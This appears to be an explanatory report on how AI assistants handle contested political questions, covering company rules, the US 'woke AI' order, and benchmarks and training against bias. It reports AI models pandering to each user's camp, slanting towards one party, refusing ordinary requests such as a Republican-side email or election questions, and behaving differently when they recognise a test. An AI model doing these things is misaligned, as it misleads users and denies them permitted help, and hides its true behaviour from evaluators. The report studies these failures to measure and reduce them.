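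OpenAI's examples don't help much with this. One asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 version are also too easy because several rules would support the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do in a difficult case. The August 2026 revision may be more useful in practice because, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which are common in questions from people in a camp.

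### What became of "Don't try to change anyone's mind"

The first draft of the Model Spec, which OpenAI released in May 2024 with *Introducing the Model Spec*, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which no longer exists. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists it among the draft's defaults. In the draft's example, a user insisted that the Earth is flat after the assistant had said otherwise, and the approved reply was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that some people would want the assistant to keep pursuing the truth.

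The rule could not be followed literally, because an honest answer about job losses will change some people's minds, whatever the assistant intends. Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley makes a stronger objection to the general idea in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). Stray points out that a machine trained to have no effect on people's beliefs would lie to stop them from changing their minds.

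OpenAI had removed the line by February 2025. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules that replaced it, including those on objectivity, sycophancy and presenting any perspective. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) pairs "avoiding steering users with an agenda" with giving critical feedback. The prohibition now applied to the assistant's motive rather than its effect on the user.

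The October 2025 edition reverses the old rule against persuasion when the user invites an argument. In its example, a user writes, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind," and the approved answer argues for taxes. The reply "You're entitled to your opinion, I'm not here to convince you!" counts as a violation, although the 2024 draft recommended almost the same reply to the flat-earther. If users haven't asked for an argument, the assistant may tell them that a theory has no evidence behind it, but still should not "try to persuade" them.

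In a passage of the 2026 version that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also asks the model to look past the user's immediate wishes and consider what they might want if they had more facts, saw consequences they had missed or took more time to think. The model can raise such points, but it must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. If an organiser is drafting a demand for higher pay, this seems to allow the assistant to warn about hours, but it would not allow the assistant to quietly draft a more moderate demand.

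### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026). It describes the character and values Anthropic hopes its model, Claude, will have, and gives fewer detailed rules than OpenAI does. Anthropic wants Claude to be rightly seen as fair by people across the political spectrum. By default, Claude should lean towards balanced information and generally avoid "unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should also make the best case for most viewpoints if asked, and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. Businesses that build products on Claude can change these defaults within limits.

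The preference for neutral terms matters because the words used in a question can greatly change the answer. OpenAI similarly instructs its assistant to avoid subjective terms on controversial topics unless it is quoting someone or citing a source.

*Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* says that, apart from prohibiting conduct nearly everyone considers wrong, Anthropic mostly avoids taking a stand on specific values, partly to be even-handed. But the constitution also condemns "epistemic cowardice", giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people. This seems at first to conflict with the advice to keep political opinions to oneself.

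The two are compatible if Claude is open about what it is withholding. A doctor can decline to tell patients how she votes, but she can't be vague about a diagnosis to avoid upsetting them. Similarly, Claude could decline to tell the shop owner whether an increase would be fair, but it would be cowardly to call the whole subject "complex" without saying plainly that the evidence on job losses is mixed and that large increases are riskier.

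This leaves much to judgment. The passage on unsolicited opinions does not settle what Claude should do when the owner asks for its opinion, and many questions mix professional judgment with political opinion. For example, an economist could give a professional answer on whether the gains from a modest increase outweigh the losses, but that answer would still depend on values.

OpenAI's rules have a different problem with candour. If a user asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action, one approved reply is "I don't have any opinions on that". But a model that picks the same side whenever someone forces it to choose has something like an opinion, and users would be better off knowing about it. When a user demands that it pick a side, OpenAI's example has the assistant flip an imaginary coin, but in practice the choice does not seem to be random. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm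 Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers when researchers made it name a candidate in nearly 500 midterm races, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%. OpenAI replied that the researchers had used its developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic argues that publishing the document lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours the company intended. All published rules have this advantage, even when models break them. If Claude slants an answer towards the organiser, for example, the organiser can cite the document and call the slant a fault.

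### Grok and Gemini

SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the company behind Grok, has published some of the standing instructions that Grok receives before each conversation. These are much shorter than OpenAI's or Anthropic's documents and change often. For a time in July 2025, Grok was instructed not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Another instruction from that year allowed Grok to ignore demands for a particular format or a partisan answer in subjective political questions, and to look for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead.

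That instruction gives the user less control than OpenAI does. If the organiser asks for a one-word verdict on the minimum wage, Grok may refuse the format and explain the evidence, which is often the better answer. But Grok could also use that permission to refuse a legitimate request for one side's case.

Google's guidelines for its Gemini app are closer to OpenAI's. On political topics, Gemini should present a range of views unless the user asks for a particular one. But Google has had Gemini decline many questions about elections and politicians. OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a polarising topic as "itself a form of agenda", because it thinks silence endorses the status quo.

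### User control and a common set of facts

OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it gives users and developers a lot of freedom, partly because it does not want to settle moral disputes itself. A union organiser can therefore tell ChatGPT to answer every question from the labour side, and a shop owner can tell it to take the employer's side. Both chose their perspective openly, so neither is deceived at the start. But after six months, they may have quite different ideas of what economists have found.

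A developer can go further and tell the assistant to take a side. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company has told the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved answer begins "No." OpenAI admits that the user may not know about the company's instruction. It says it generally allows this, though deceptive uses may break its other policies. It applies a stricter standard to ChatGPT itself, which must not let a third party's customisation introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

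The stricter standard protects ChatGPT users from other companies' instructions, but it doesn't stop users from asking for a partisan research assistant themselves. This is defensible, since adults can also subscribe to partisan magazines. A partisan assistant could still use the same facts as other assistants. OpenAI's rules encourage this but don't quite require it, because a user can explicitly override even the rule against lying, an option meant for cases such as satire.

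Memory makes the boundary harder to see. The 2026 version of the Model Spec has a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what a user wants. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of the request, and should work the information in silently or naturally where it can. That is sensible when the information is that the user owns a hardware shop and wants an example with a payroll, but it is a poor rule if the assistant has also inferred the owner's politics, because users can't correct for a silent adjustment.

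### Objections that nobody asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their assistants to volunteer some information, but under different conditions. OpenAI's rule against lying forbids the assistant from withholding anything that would materially change the user's understanding. Anthropic wants Claude to volunteer information if Claude reasonably concludes that the user would want it.

An organiser writing a leaflet might believe that a higher minimum wage has no drawbacks. Evidence that employers sometimes cut hours would materially change that belief, so an assistant following OpenAI's rule would probably mention it. It is less certain that the organiser would want to hear it. Most people would like to know about an objection before an opponent raises it in public, but a committed member of a camp may not want it raised at all. An assistant that goes by users' wishes could therefore keep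 quiet with the people who most need to hear the objection. An assistant that took OpenAI's rule literally would include far too much, because a great many facts could change someone's understanding of the minimum wage.

Neither company says how serious an objection must be for the assistant to raise it, or whether the assistant should raise it again if the user dismisses it. They also don't say whether objections should depend on the user's camp or only on the claim. OpenAI's root-level fairness rule, which calls for "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations", is a reason to base them only on the claim.

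### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies to the language models that federal agencies buy, not to those that companies sell to the public. One of its examples of what to prevent is a model that would not misgender a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's Model Spec includes nearly the same case and gives "Yes" as the only approved answer to whether misgendering would be acceptable.

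Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend money, turned the order's two principles into guidance for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Under the first principle, "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

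This allows most of what a good assistant would do. An official who asks for the best case against the minimum wage has prompted a partisan answer, so the model can give one. A set of labelled perspectives also seems to pass, because users can see the slant. A hidden instruction to oppose affirmative action would probably fail, although OpenAI generally permits such instructions.

It is harder to tell whether the ban covers accommodation, in which a model sides with whoever is asking. The ban applies to judgments that developers build in intentionally, and no developer intends accommodation. A slant that a model picks up from its training data may fall outside the ban for the same reason. If a user mentions being a conservative and the model leans right, a vendor could even say that the user prompted the slant. The principle of truth-seeking would still apply to any false statement, but not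 clearly to a selective choice of true ones.

The guidance of 11 December 2025 relies mainly on paperwork. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and every new contract for a language model must include terms on the two principles. At a minimum, agencies must ask the vendor for four things:

- its policy on acceptable use
- summaries of the model, system or training data
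- guides for users
- a way to report answers that break the principles.

An agency that wants more can ask for the model's standing instructions on how to handle contradictory information, changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and the results of any tests for bias. Vought lets each agency decide whether it needs such results, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* presented the guidance as an instruction to vendors to measure political bias. The guidance mentions pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of a test, but it sets no pass mark. A model could do well on such pairs and still tell each official what they wanted to hear.

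Vendors that refuse to correct a violation can lose the contract. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. Agencies also don't have to apply them to models they obtain under a free open-source licence. The guidance expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise. Agencies have begun to act on it. In May 2026, for example, the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) passed the requirements on to the department's purchasing staff.

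### Who decides what is neutral?

The main objection to the order is that it lets the state define neutrality, and that the administration has already shown which camp it is targeting. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma, and counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. Researchers disagree about how much unconscious bias affects behaviour, and if a model followed the principle of truth-seeking, its answers would have to reflect that. But a vendor that wanted to keep its contract might find it safer to have the model play the concept down. Vague terms add to the pressure, because a company that can't tell what the order prohibits has a reason to avoid anything that might break it.

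Supporters reply that the government is only choosing what to buy. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate what models do in the private market. Supporters also think the problem is real. The Washington Examiner reports that the order responded to concerns that models could undermine Republican and conservative causes. The survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall gives those concerns some support, since Democrats as well as Republicans thought most models leaned left. Vought's version of the second principle leaves out the order's reference to DEI, so as written it protects both camps equally, and a later administration could use it against a model that leaned right.

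That last point may worry critics more than it reassures them. If the meaning of neutrality can change with the presidency, companies will have to watch who is in office. The effect on ordinary users depends on whether companies adjust one model for everyone or give federal customers separate instructions, which the guidance allows. A government that regulates the private market can go much further. China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and a Chinese assistant that answered a question about Tiananmen Square as OpenAI's rules require would get its developer into trouble.

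Companies have been wary of promising neutrality. In January 2025, OpenAI removed a statement that models should be "politically unbiased by default" from a policy document. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* reports that the company said it wanted to streamline the text and that the Model Spec still stressed objectivity.

Stray proposes a definition that neither a government nor a company would control. He thinks "objectivity" is too incoherent to be useful, and that accuracy isn't enough because people can deceive with true facts. He would judge an answer to a controversial question by asking people on each side whether it fairly includes their perspective. By this standard, which he calls "maximum equal approval", the best answer wins approval from the same percentage of people on each side, and that percentage is as high as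 possible.

Suppose 90% of organisers and 50% of shop owners approve of one summary of the minimum-wage debate, while 65% of each group approve of another. If the groups are the same size, the first has more support overall, at 70%. The second is better by Stray's definition, because both groups approve of it equally. An agency could put that definition in a contract without deciding which ideas are dogmas.

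Someone would still have to choose the sides, and a government could influence the result through that choice. The test also doesn't ensure that the summary is true, so an agency would need the truth-seeking principle as well. But the test would let the people who disagree judge fairness instead of officials, and an administration of either party would find it harder to manipulate.

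## How can each way of answering be measured?

No single test covers every way of answering a contested question. Some tests compare the answers a model gives to different users, some compare the answers it gives to opposite requests, and others judge each answer on its own. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another, so a high score means little unless the reader knows which kind was used.

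### Average stance and stance shift

The identity-swap test is the most direct way to detect accommodation. The tester asks the model the same question about the minimum wage in two fresh conversations, once as the organiser and once as the shop owner. A person or an LLM grader (a language model that marks another model's answers against written criteria) then scores both answers for political slant. Before scoring, the tester should delete phrases such as "as a union organiser" so that the scorer can't tell who asked.

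The table shows how four invented models might score on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

| Model | Answer to a left-wing user | Answer to a right-wing user | Average stance | Stance shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panderer | −6 | +6 | 0 | +12 |
| Partisan | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Model that always argues back | +4 | −4 | 0 | −8 |
| Synthesiser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average stance is the mean of the two scores. The stance shift here is the right-wing user's score minus the left-wing user's. A positive shift means the model moves towards each user's camp, and a negative shift means it moves away.

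A tester needs both the average and the stance shift. The panderer and the model that always argues back have the same average as the synthesiser, because each slants one answer to the left and the other equally far to the right. A tester who published only the average would therefore criticise only the partisan, which tells both users the same thing. The stance shift distinguishes the two models that treat users differently, but the partisan gets a perfect score on it.

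A score of 0 with both users doesn't guarantee a good answer. A model that says only "this is a complex issue" would probably get that score, and so might one that treats a settled fact as open. On a settled question, the correct answer may be well to one side of the scale, but the stance shift should still be zero.

Shifts can also cancel out across questions. If a model's answers move 8 points toward the user's camp on gun control and 8 points away from it on the minimum wage, its average shift is zero. The tester could ignore the signs and average the sizes of the shifts, but models rarely give exactly the same answer twice, so even a model unaffected by the user's camp would seem to shift a little. To measure this random variation, the tester can send the same prompt twice, or change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the user's home town.

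*Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of bias about international conflicts, shows how much difference a control can make. It measured how unequally seven models analysed legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries, and compared the main pairs of countries with control pairs. Qwen3.5-122B had the highest disparity score on the main pairs, at 4.96, but it scored just 2.11 lower on the control pairs, so more than half of the apparent bias also appeared there. All seven models still scored significantly worse on the main pairs.

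### Equal effort for opposite requests

Anthropic's paired-prompts test checks whether a model helps one side as well as the other. The requests in each pair take opposing perspectives on the same topic. For the minimum wage, one request might be for a persuasive essay in favour of an increase and the other for an essay against it. The model answers each request separately, and an LLM grader then compares the answers. The automated version that Anthropic published in November 2025 has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. They cover nine types of task, including essays, funny stories, evaluations of evidence and questions about whether the model would support a policy.

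The test produces three scores:

- **Even-handedness** is high when both answers have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- **Opposing perspectives** records how often answers include counterarguments, caveats or uncertainty.
- **Refusals** records how often the model declines to help.

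The table shows even-handedness scores Anthropic has published since then. The October 2026 figures are as reported in The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

| Published | Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
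| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 89% |
| November 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, without standing instructions | 94.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, without standing instructions | 98.3% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

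In 2025, only Llama 4 was far behind. GPT-5's lower score is hard to interpret because Anthropic tested GPT-5 and Gemini without standing instructions but tested Claude, Grok and Llama with theirs. Anthropic says such instructions can appreciably change a model's even-handedness. The April 2026 scores, from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), were about the same as those from 2025.

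The September figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. If every pair counts equally, the number of uneven pairs fell from about 69 with Mythos 5 to about 23. Most of the improvement came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one. Refusals also fell, from 5.1% to 2.1%. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

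Small score differences between these releases don't mean much. Anthropic updates the evaluation from time to time, which also changes the scores of older models. Once models score 99%, the test can hardly rank them or show further improvement.

The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could not find how many pairs or which grader Anthropic had used for the 99% result, so it ran its own test with 36 pairs and two graders from other companies. One grader judged Claude Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on all 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34, and the other gave each model 35. These results fit Anthropic's, but a model that passes 34 of 36 pairs could have a true rate as low as 82%.

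The site's repeated prompts revealed more. GPT-6 Luna refused to write the Republican version of an email to a neighbour in seven of ten attempts, and the Democratic version in one of ten. A tester who tried each version once would often have seen the model treat both alike.

### Why a panderer can pass

A panderer could score close to 100% for even-handedness on paired prompts, because the score measures whether both answers show equal effort, not what stance they take. Given one prompt in favour of a higher minimum wage and one against, it argues enthusiastically for each prompt's side, with the same depth, quality and evidence. The two answers might be at −6 and +6 on the −10 to +10 scale without lowering the even-handedness score.

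A model that panders to each camp would score low on opposing perspectives, because it would seldom mention objections. Its refusal score wouldn't reveal the pandering, since it would refuse almost nothing and so look open. The sign of pandering is therefore high even-handedness with few refusals and few opposing perspectives.

A model can show this pattern without pandering, because anyone who asks for a persuasive essay wants a one-sided answer, and a model that provides one is following instructions. In 2025 Anthropic found opposing perspectives in 46% of Claude Opus 4.1's answers and 35% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but those figures don't show how many of the other answers should have included them. A tester should calculate the score separately for each type of task, because missing objections are acceptable in a persuasive essay but worrying when the user asked the model to evaluate the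 evidence. It is also useful to ask for the model's own view. If it says that it supports a higher minimum wage in one answer and opposes it in the other, it has contradicted itself, even if both answers are polite and thorough.

A model that always argues back could get three scores similar to the synthesiser's, because it might answer both requests equally fully and mention plenty of counterarguments. Distinguishing the two would require a measure of stance.

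### Five kinds of bias in a single answer

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead grades each answer separately. The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics drawn from party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative wording. An LLM grader, GPT-5 thinking, checks each answer for five kinds of bias. The examples in the table are invented replies to a union organiser.

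| Kind of bias | What the grader looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts | "Your so-called 'starvation wages' are just the market at work." |
| User escalation | Echoing and amplifying the user's slant | "Yes, greedy employers are starving their workers." |
| Personal political expression | Giving political opinions as the model's own | "I think the minimum wage should rise." |
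| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasising one legitimate view when the user hasn't asked for one side | Mentioning only the studies that found no job losses |
| Political refusal | Declining to engage without a good reason | "I can't discuss wage policy." |

These categories catch more than the paired prompts do. Escalation is typical of a panderer, and invalidation is typical of a model that argues back. The exception for users who want one side also solves the problem with persuasive essays. But a careful panderer could avoid inflammatory language and favour the organiser's side only a little. A grader who sees only that answer might miss the slant, which would be much easier to see beside the answer given to the shop owner.

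The grader combines the five categories into a score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The Decoder reports an example in which a user asks why the United States spends money on "endless wars" instead of healthcare or education. An answer that openly agreed with the criticism scored 0.67, and one that set out several perspectives scored 0.00.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and said its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. The standard is strict, and even OpenAI's own reference answers didn't average zero. Bias most often appeared as personal opinions, one-sided coverage or escalation, while refusals and invalidation were rare. An average doesn't show how bias is spread across answers. A score of 0.10 could mean that every answer was slightly slanted, or that one in seven was as bad as the answer about endless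 wars and the rest scored zero.

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. The figure is so low partly because most people aren't asking about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that 5.75% of US conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's traffic were similar, 0.01% of all responses would be about 1 in 575 of the political ones. That is still rare, but real traffic contains only one answer to each question, so this method would miss much of the accommodation that an identity-swap test detects. With users' permission, a developer could look for it by having the model answer real questions again without the user's profile.

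### Liberal prompts or conservative cues?

OpenAI found that strongly charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones did. In Törnberg and Schimmel's identity-swap test, by contrast, a conservative label moved answers much further than a progressive one. Both results can be true of the same model because the tests measure different things.

Suppose a model with no information about the user scores −3, a left lean. A charged liberal prompt moves the score to −5, and a charged conservative prompt moves it to +2.

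| Prompt | Model's stance | Movement from baseline | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −3 | none | 3 |
| Charged liberal | −5 | 2 | 5 |
| Charged conservative | +2 | 5 | 2 |

An identity-swap test measures how far an answer moves, so the conservative prompt seems to have the stronger effect. OpenAI's score is closer to the last column, because it measures how biased an answer is, regardless of direction. By that measure, the liberal prompt is worse because it adds to the model's existing lean. The conservative prompt counters that lean and leaves the answer nearer the centre than it began.

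OpenAI doesn't explain its result, so this is only the most likely explanation. The kind of cue probably matters too. OpenAI varied the slant and anger of the question, while Törnberg and Schimmel stated the user's politics. In the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, loaded wording from the liberal side moved answers more than loaded wording from the other side, even though the study measured movement.

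OpenAI's charged prompts may also differ in strength. The liberal question about the US border describes its defences as "racist border militarization" and mentions dying children. The conservative one reads, "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control." It is hard to say which is angrier, so a tester could ask people from both camps to rate each prompt's anger and keep only the pairs that match. Publishing the direction of each answer, along with the answer to the neutral version, would then show whether the explanation above is right.

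### How many positions an answer covers

A model might treat two camps equally but leave out a third. Benchmarks of Overton pluralism check for this by measuring how many of the reasonable positions an answer covers. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, tested eight models on 60 questions with 1,208 people, chosen to represent the US population. The procedure sorts people's opinions on a question into clusters, then asks people whether a model's answer represents their view. A position counts as covered if the people who hold it feel well represented. For each question, *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* defines coverage as:

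coverage = number of positions covered ÷ number of reasonable positions

Suppose there are four reasonable positions on the minimum wage. If the supporters of only two feel represented by an answer, it scores 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* reports that the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 the highest. These scores are poor, but they don't mean that the answers left out three-fifths of all positions, because an answer can mention a position so briefly or unsympathetically that the people who hold it don't feel represented. Asking those people detects this failure, which counting positions would miss.

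The models' ranking is less certain than their low scores. In an earlier version of the study, with 100 people and 30 questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that o4-mini scored highest and most models scored about the same. With top scores this close, a different sample of people or questions can easily change which model ranks first.

Coverage shouldn't be the only goal. The formula above gives a position with 5% support the same weight as one with 50%. This protects small camps, but it doesn't measure whether the answer makes their size clear. The formula also doesn't measure accuracy, so it suits only questions without a single correct answer. A long answer with a paragraph for every camp might also score well but be tedious to read.

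Another kind of coverage test looks at many answers together. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* tests whether a model's outputs cover the range of responses that people give, without first sorting people into groups or opinions. This is useful for finding out whether models all say similar things, but it would be a bad way to catch a panderer. A model that gave organisers the labour view and owners the employer's view could produce a wide range of answers overall, even if no user saw more than one side.

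### Judges from the camps

To give a model an Ideological Turing Test, the tester asks it and several real shop owners the same questions, such as why they oppose a higher minimum wage and what would change their minds. Other shop owners then read the answers without names and try to pick out the model's. If there are equal numbers of model and human answers and the judges are right about half the time, the model has passed. With 100 independent judgments, anything between about 40 and 60 correct could be luck. The tester repeats the procedure with union organisers, because a model might represent one camp accurately and caricature the other.

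Judges may also recognise a model by its prose. If the owners write short, angry paragraphs and the model writes tidy ones, judges can pick out the model without noticing anything wrong with its argument. An editor could first put all the answers in the same style, as long as the editor keeps the owners' real reasons. It also helps to ask judges why they chose an answer, because a developer can learn much more from "No owner would say that about payroll tax" than from "it sounded like a robot".

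Anthropic says it wants Claude to pass the Ideological Turing Test, but its paired prompts can't measure whether Claude does. An LLM grader compares the two answers with each other, and nobody from either camp checks whether they are authentic. An assistant that panders might also do well on the test because it is practiced at sounding like each side, so an identity-swap test is still necessary.

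People from opposing camps can also rate ordinary answers for slant, as in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. The tester shows both groups the same answer, asks which side it favours, and compares their average ratings. This detects an assistant that favours one camp, and it can also reveal loaded words that an LLM grader has learned to treat as normal.

But the tester should ask each camp to rate the answers that the assistant gave the other camp. If organisers rate only what it told organisers, and owners rate only what it told owners, an assistant that panders will get excellent ratings, because people tend to see a chatbot that agrees with them as unbiased. When the owners read what it told the organisers, they will notice that it left out hours and prices.

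### Can the graders be trusted?

Asking people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so the developers' tests use LLM graders, which agree with each other more often than people do. When Anthropic compared graders on individual pairs of answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. In a similar evaluation, human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time.

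These percentages are less impressive than they look, because graders who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. The six models in Anthropic's 2025 comparison had an average even-handedness score of about 90%. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, both would pass 81% of the pairs and both would fail 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time. Compared with that, 92% is moderately good, and the humans' 85% is barely better than chance. This comparison is rough, since the pairs that people graded may have been harder or more varied.

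Consistent graders can also make the same mistake. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three models as judges: Grok-4.1, chosen as the furthest right of the models it tested, GPT-4.1-mini as the furthest left, and Claude-3.7-Sonnet as relatively central. They agreed closely, scoring 0.84 to 0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, but they rated a deliberately balanced answer left of centre. They could still tell left-leaning, balanced and right-leaning answers apart, so their rankings are more useful than the exact positions they assign.

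An error of this kind affects the average stance much more than the stance shift. Suppose a grader places every answer 2 points too far left. The synthesiser's scores become −2 and −2, so it looks like a mild partisan. The panderer's scores become −8 and +4, but they still differ by 12. This is a good reason to trust findings about accommodation more than findings about where a model stands. However, the errors don't cancel out if the grader is harsher on one side than the other.

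Companies also mostly use their own models as graders. Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude, and OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking to grade GPT-5. Anthropic's 2025 results show little sign of crude favouritism, since Claude scored Gemini and Grok slightly higher than itself. A subtler risk is that the grader and the model it grades may have learned the same standard for a good answer, because the same company trained both.

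When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts that Claude had graded, their grades differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one merely said that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives, or when one side's case was clearly more persuasive. Claude failed such pairs because it gave more weight to whether the answers were comparable in substance and presentation. Claude was right by most users' standards, because someone who asks for an argument and gets a platitude hasn't been treated equally. A developer who used only the more lenient grader could have raised the score by making the model vaguer.

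Graders from several companies are better than one, and people should check a sample of their grades, especially where the graders disagree. Using human graders from only one camp would replace one bias with another.

### Other countries, longer conversations and models that notice tests

Anthropic's paired prompts mostly concern US politics, and OpenAI began its testing with US English. OpenAI says that early results show the same kinds of bias in other regions, but a model may not treat the parties in another country equally well. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how models pass on information about German and Dutch parties. Scores for the German parties ranged from 94% to 99% under normal conditions, and the gaps grew when the information was imperfect. On average, the best-treated and worst-treated parties were 4.7 percentage points apart for GPT, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. When relevant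 information was missing, Qwen's score for the left-wing party Die Linke was 28 points below its scores for the others.

The gaps came mainly from how faithfully the models used their information and how well they conveyed its limits. Measures of impartiality contributed little, so a test that looked only for partisan language would have missed most of these gaps.

The format of a test also affects the results. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) assessed models' stances on politicians' social media posts with five structured prompts, as well as open-ended replies and comments, and found limited consistency between the methods. Results from a single format are therefore weak evidence of a model's general politics. Anthropic's and OpenAI's main results come from answers to one prompt at a time. An assistant that is balanced in its first answer may yield to the user's objections by its tenth, so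 testers should repeat identity-swap tests over whole conversations, with the same objections from each side.

Public tests let outsiders check a company's results, but developers can train on them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 new training pairs from the categories and task types in Anthropic's dataset, then planned to measure the effect with Anthropic's test. The design is reasonable, but a higher score could come partly from practice on similar material. To check for this, testers can keep some topics secret or try the model on a dispute that the training didn't cover. A model that has become fairer about abortion and gun control should also be fairer about Bayesian and frequentist statistics.

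Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of Anthropic's behavioural audits, Claude Mythos 5.2 showed internal signs of treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Those audits weren't about political bias, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how the awareness changes behaviour. It could make the model more careful, less careful or neither.

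Models can probably easily recognise short political questions with obvious party labels as tests. The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study usually guessed that an unknown person asking such questions was a researcher or pollster. A more realistic test would mention the user's camp in passing during an ordinary task. The tester could ask for help with a care home's rota or a shop's payroll, add a question about the minimum wage halfway through, and compare what the model tells users from each camp about jobs.

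## How can each way of answering be trained?

Developers have several tested ways to train an assistant out of accommodation, because they only need to teach it to ignore some facts about the user when answering. Training it to steelman or to write a fair synthesis is harder, since people from the camps have to judge the result. With any of these methods, an assistant may improve only on the questions used in training.

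### Examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant

Ordinary preference training tends to reward agreement, so one remedy is to add examples that don't reward it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, built such examples from 17 public text-classification datasets. Each example contained a claim known to be true or false, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. An invented professor with a random name, age and university agreed or disagreed with the claim, and the model then had to judge it. The professor was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the model could do well only by ignoring the professor's opinion.

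The researchers first removed every claim that the model got wrong when the prompt included no opinion. If a model can't reliably classify a claim as true or false, it can't learn from that claim that the opinion is irrelevant, and it may learn to guess instead. One mid-sized model behaved erratically on a later test without this filter and was almost always right with it.

After this training, Google's now-obsolete Flan-PaLM models repeated the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often on Perez and colleagues' questions about politics, philosophy and language processing. The improvement was modest, but the training examples had only asked about matters with clear answers. The larger models also stopped agreeing with users who endorsed obviously wrong sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. The smallest model got worse, and agreed with the wrong sums whether or not the user did.

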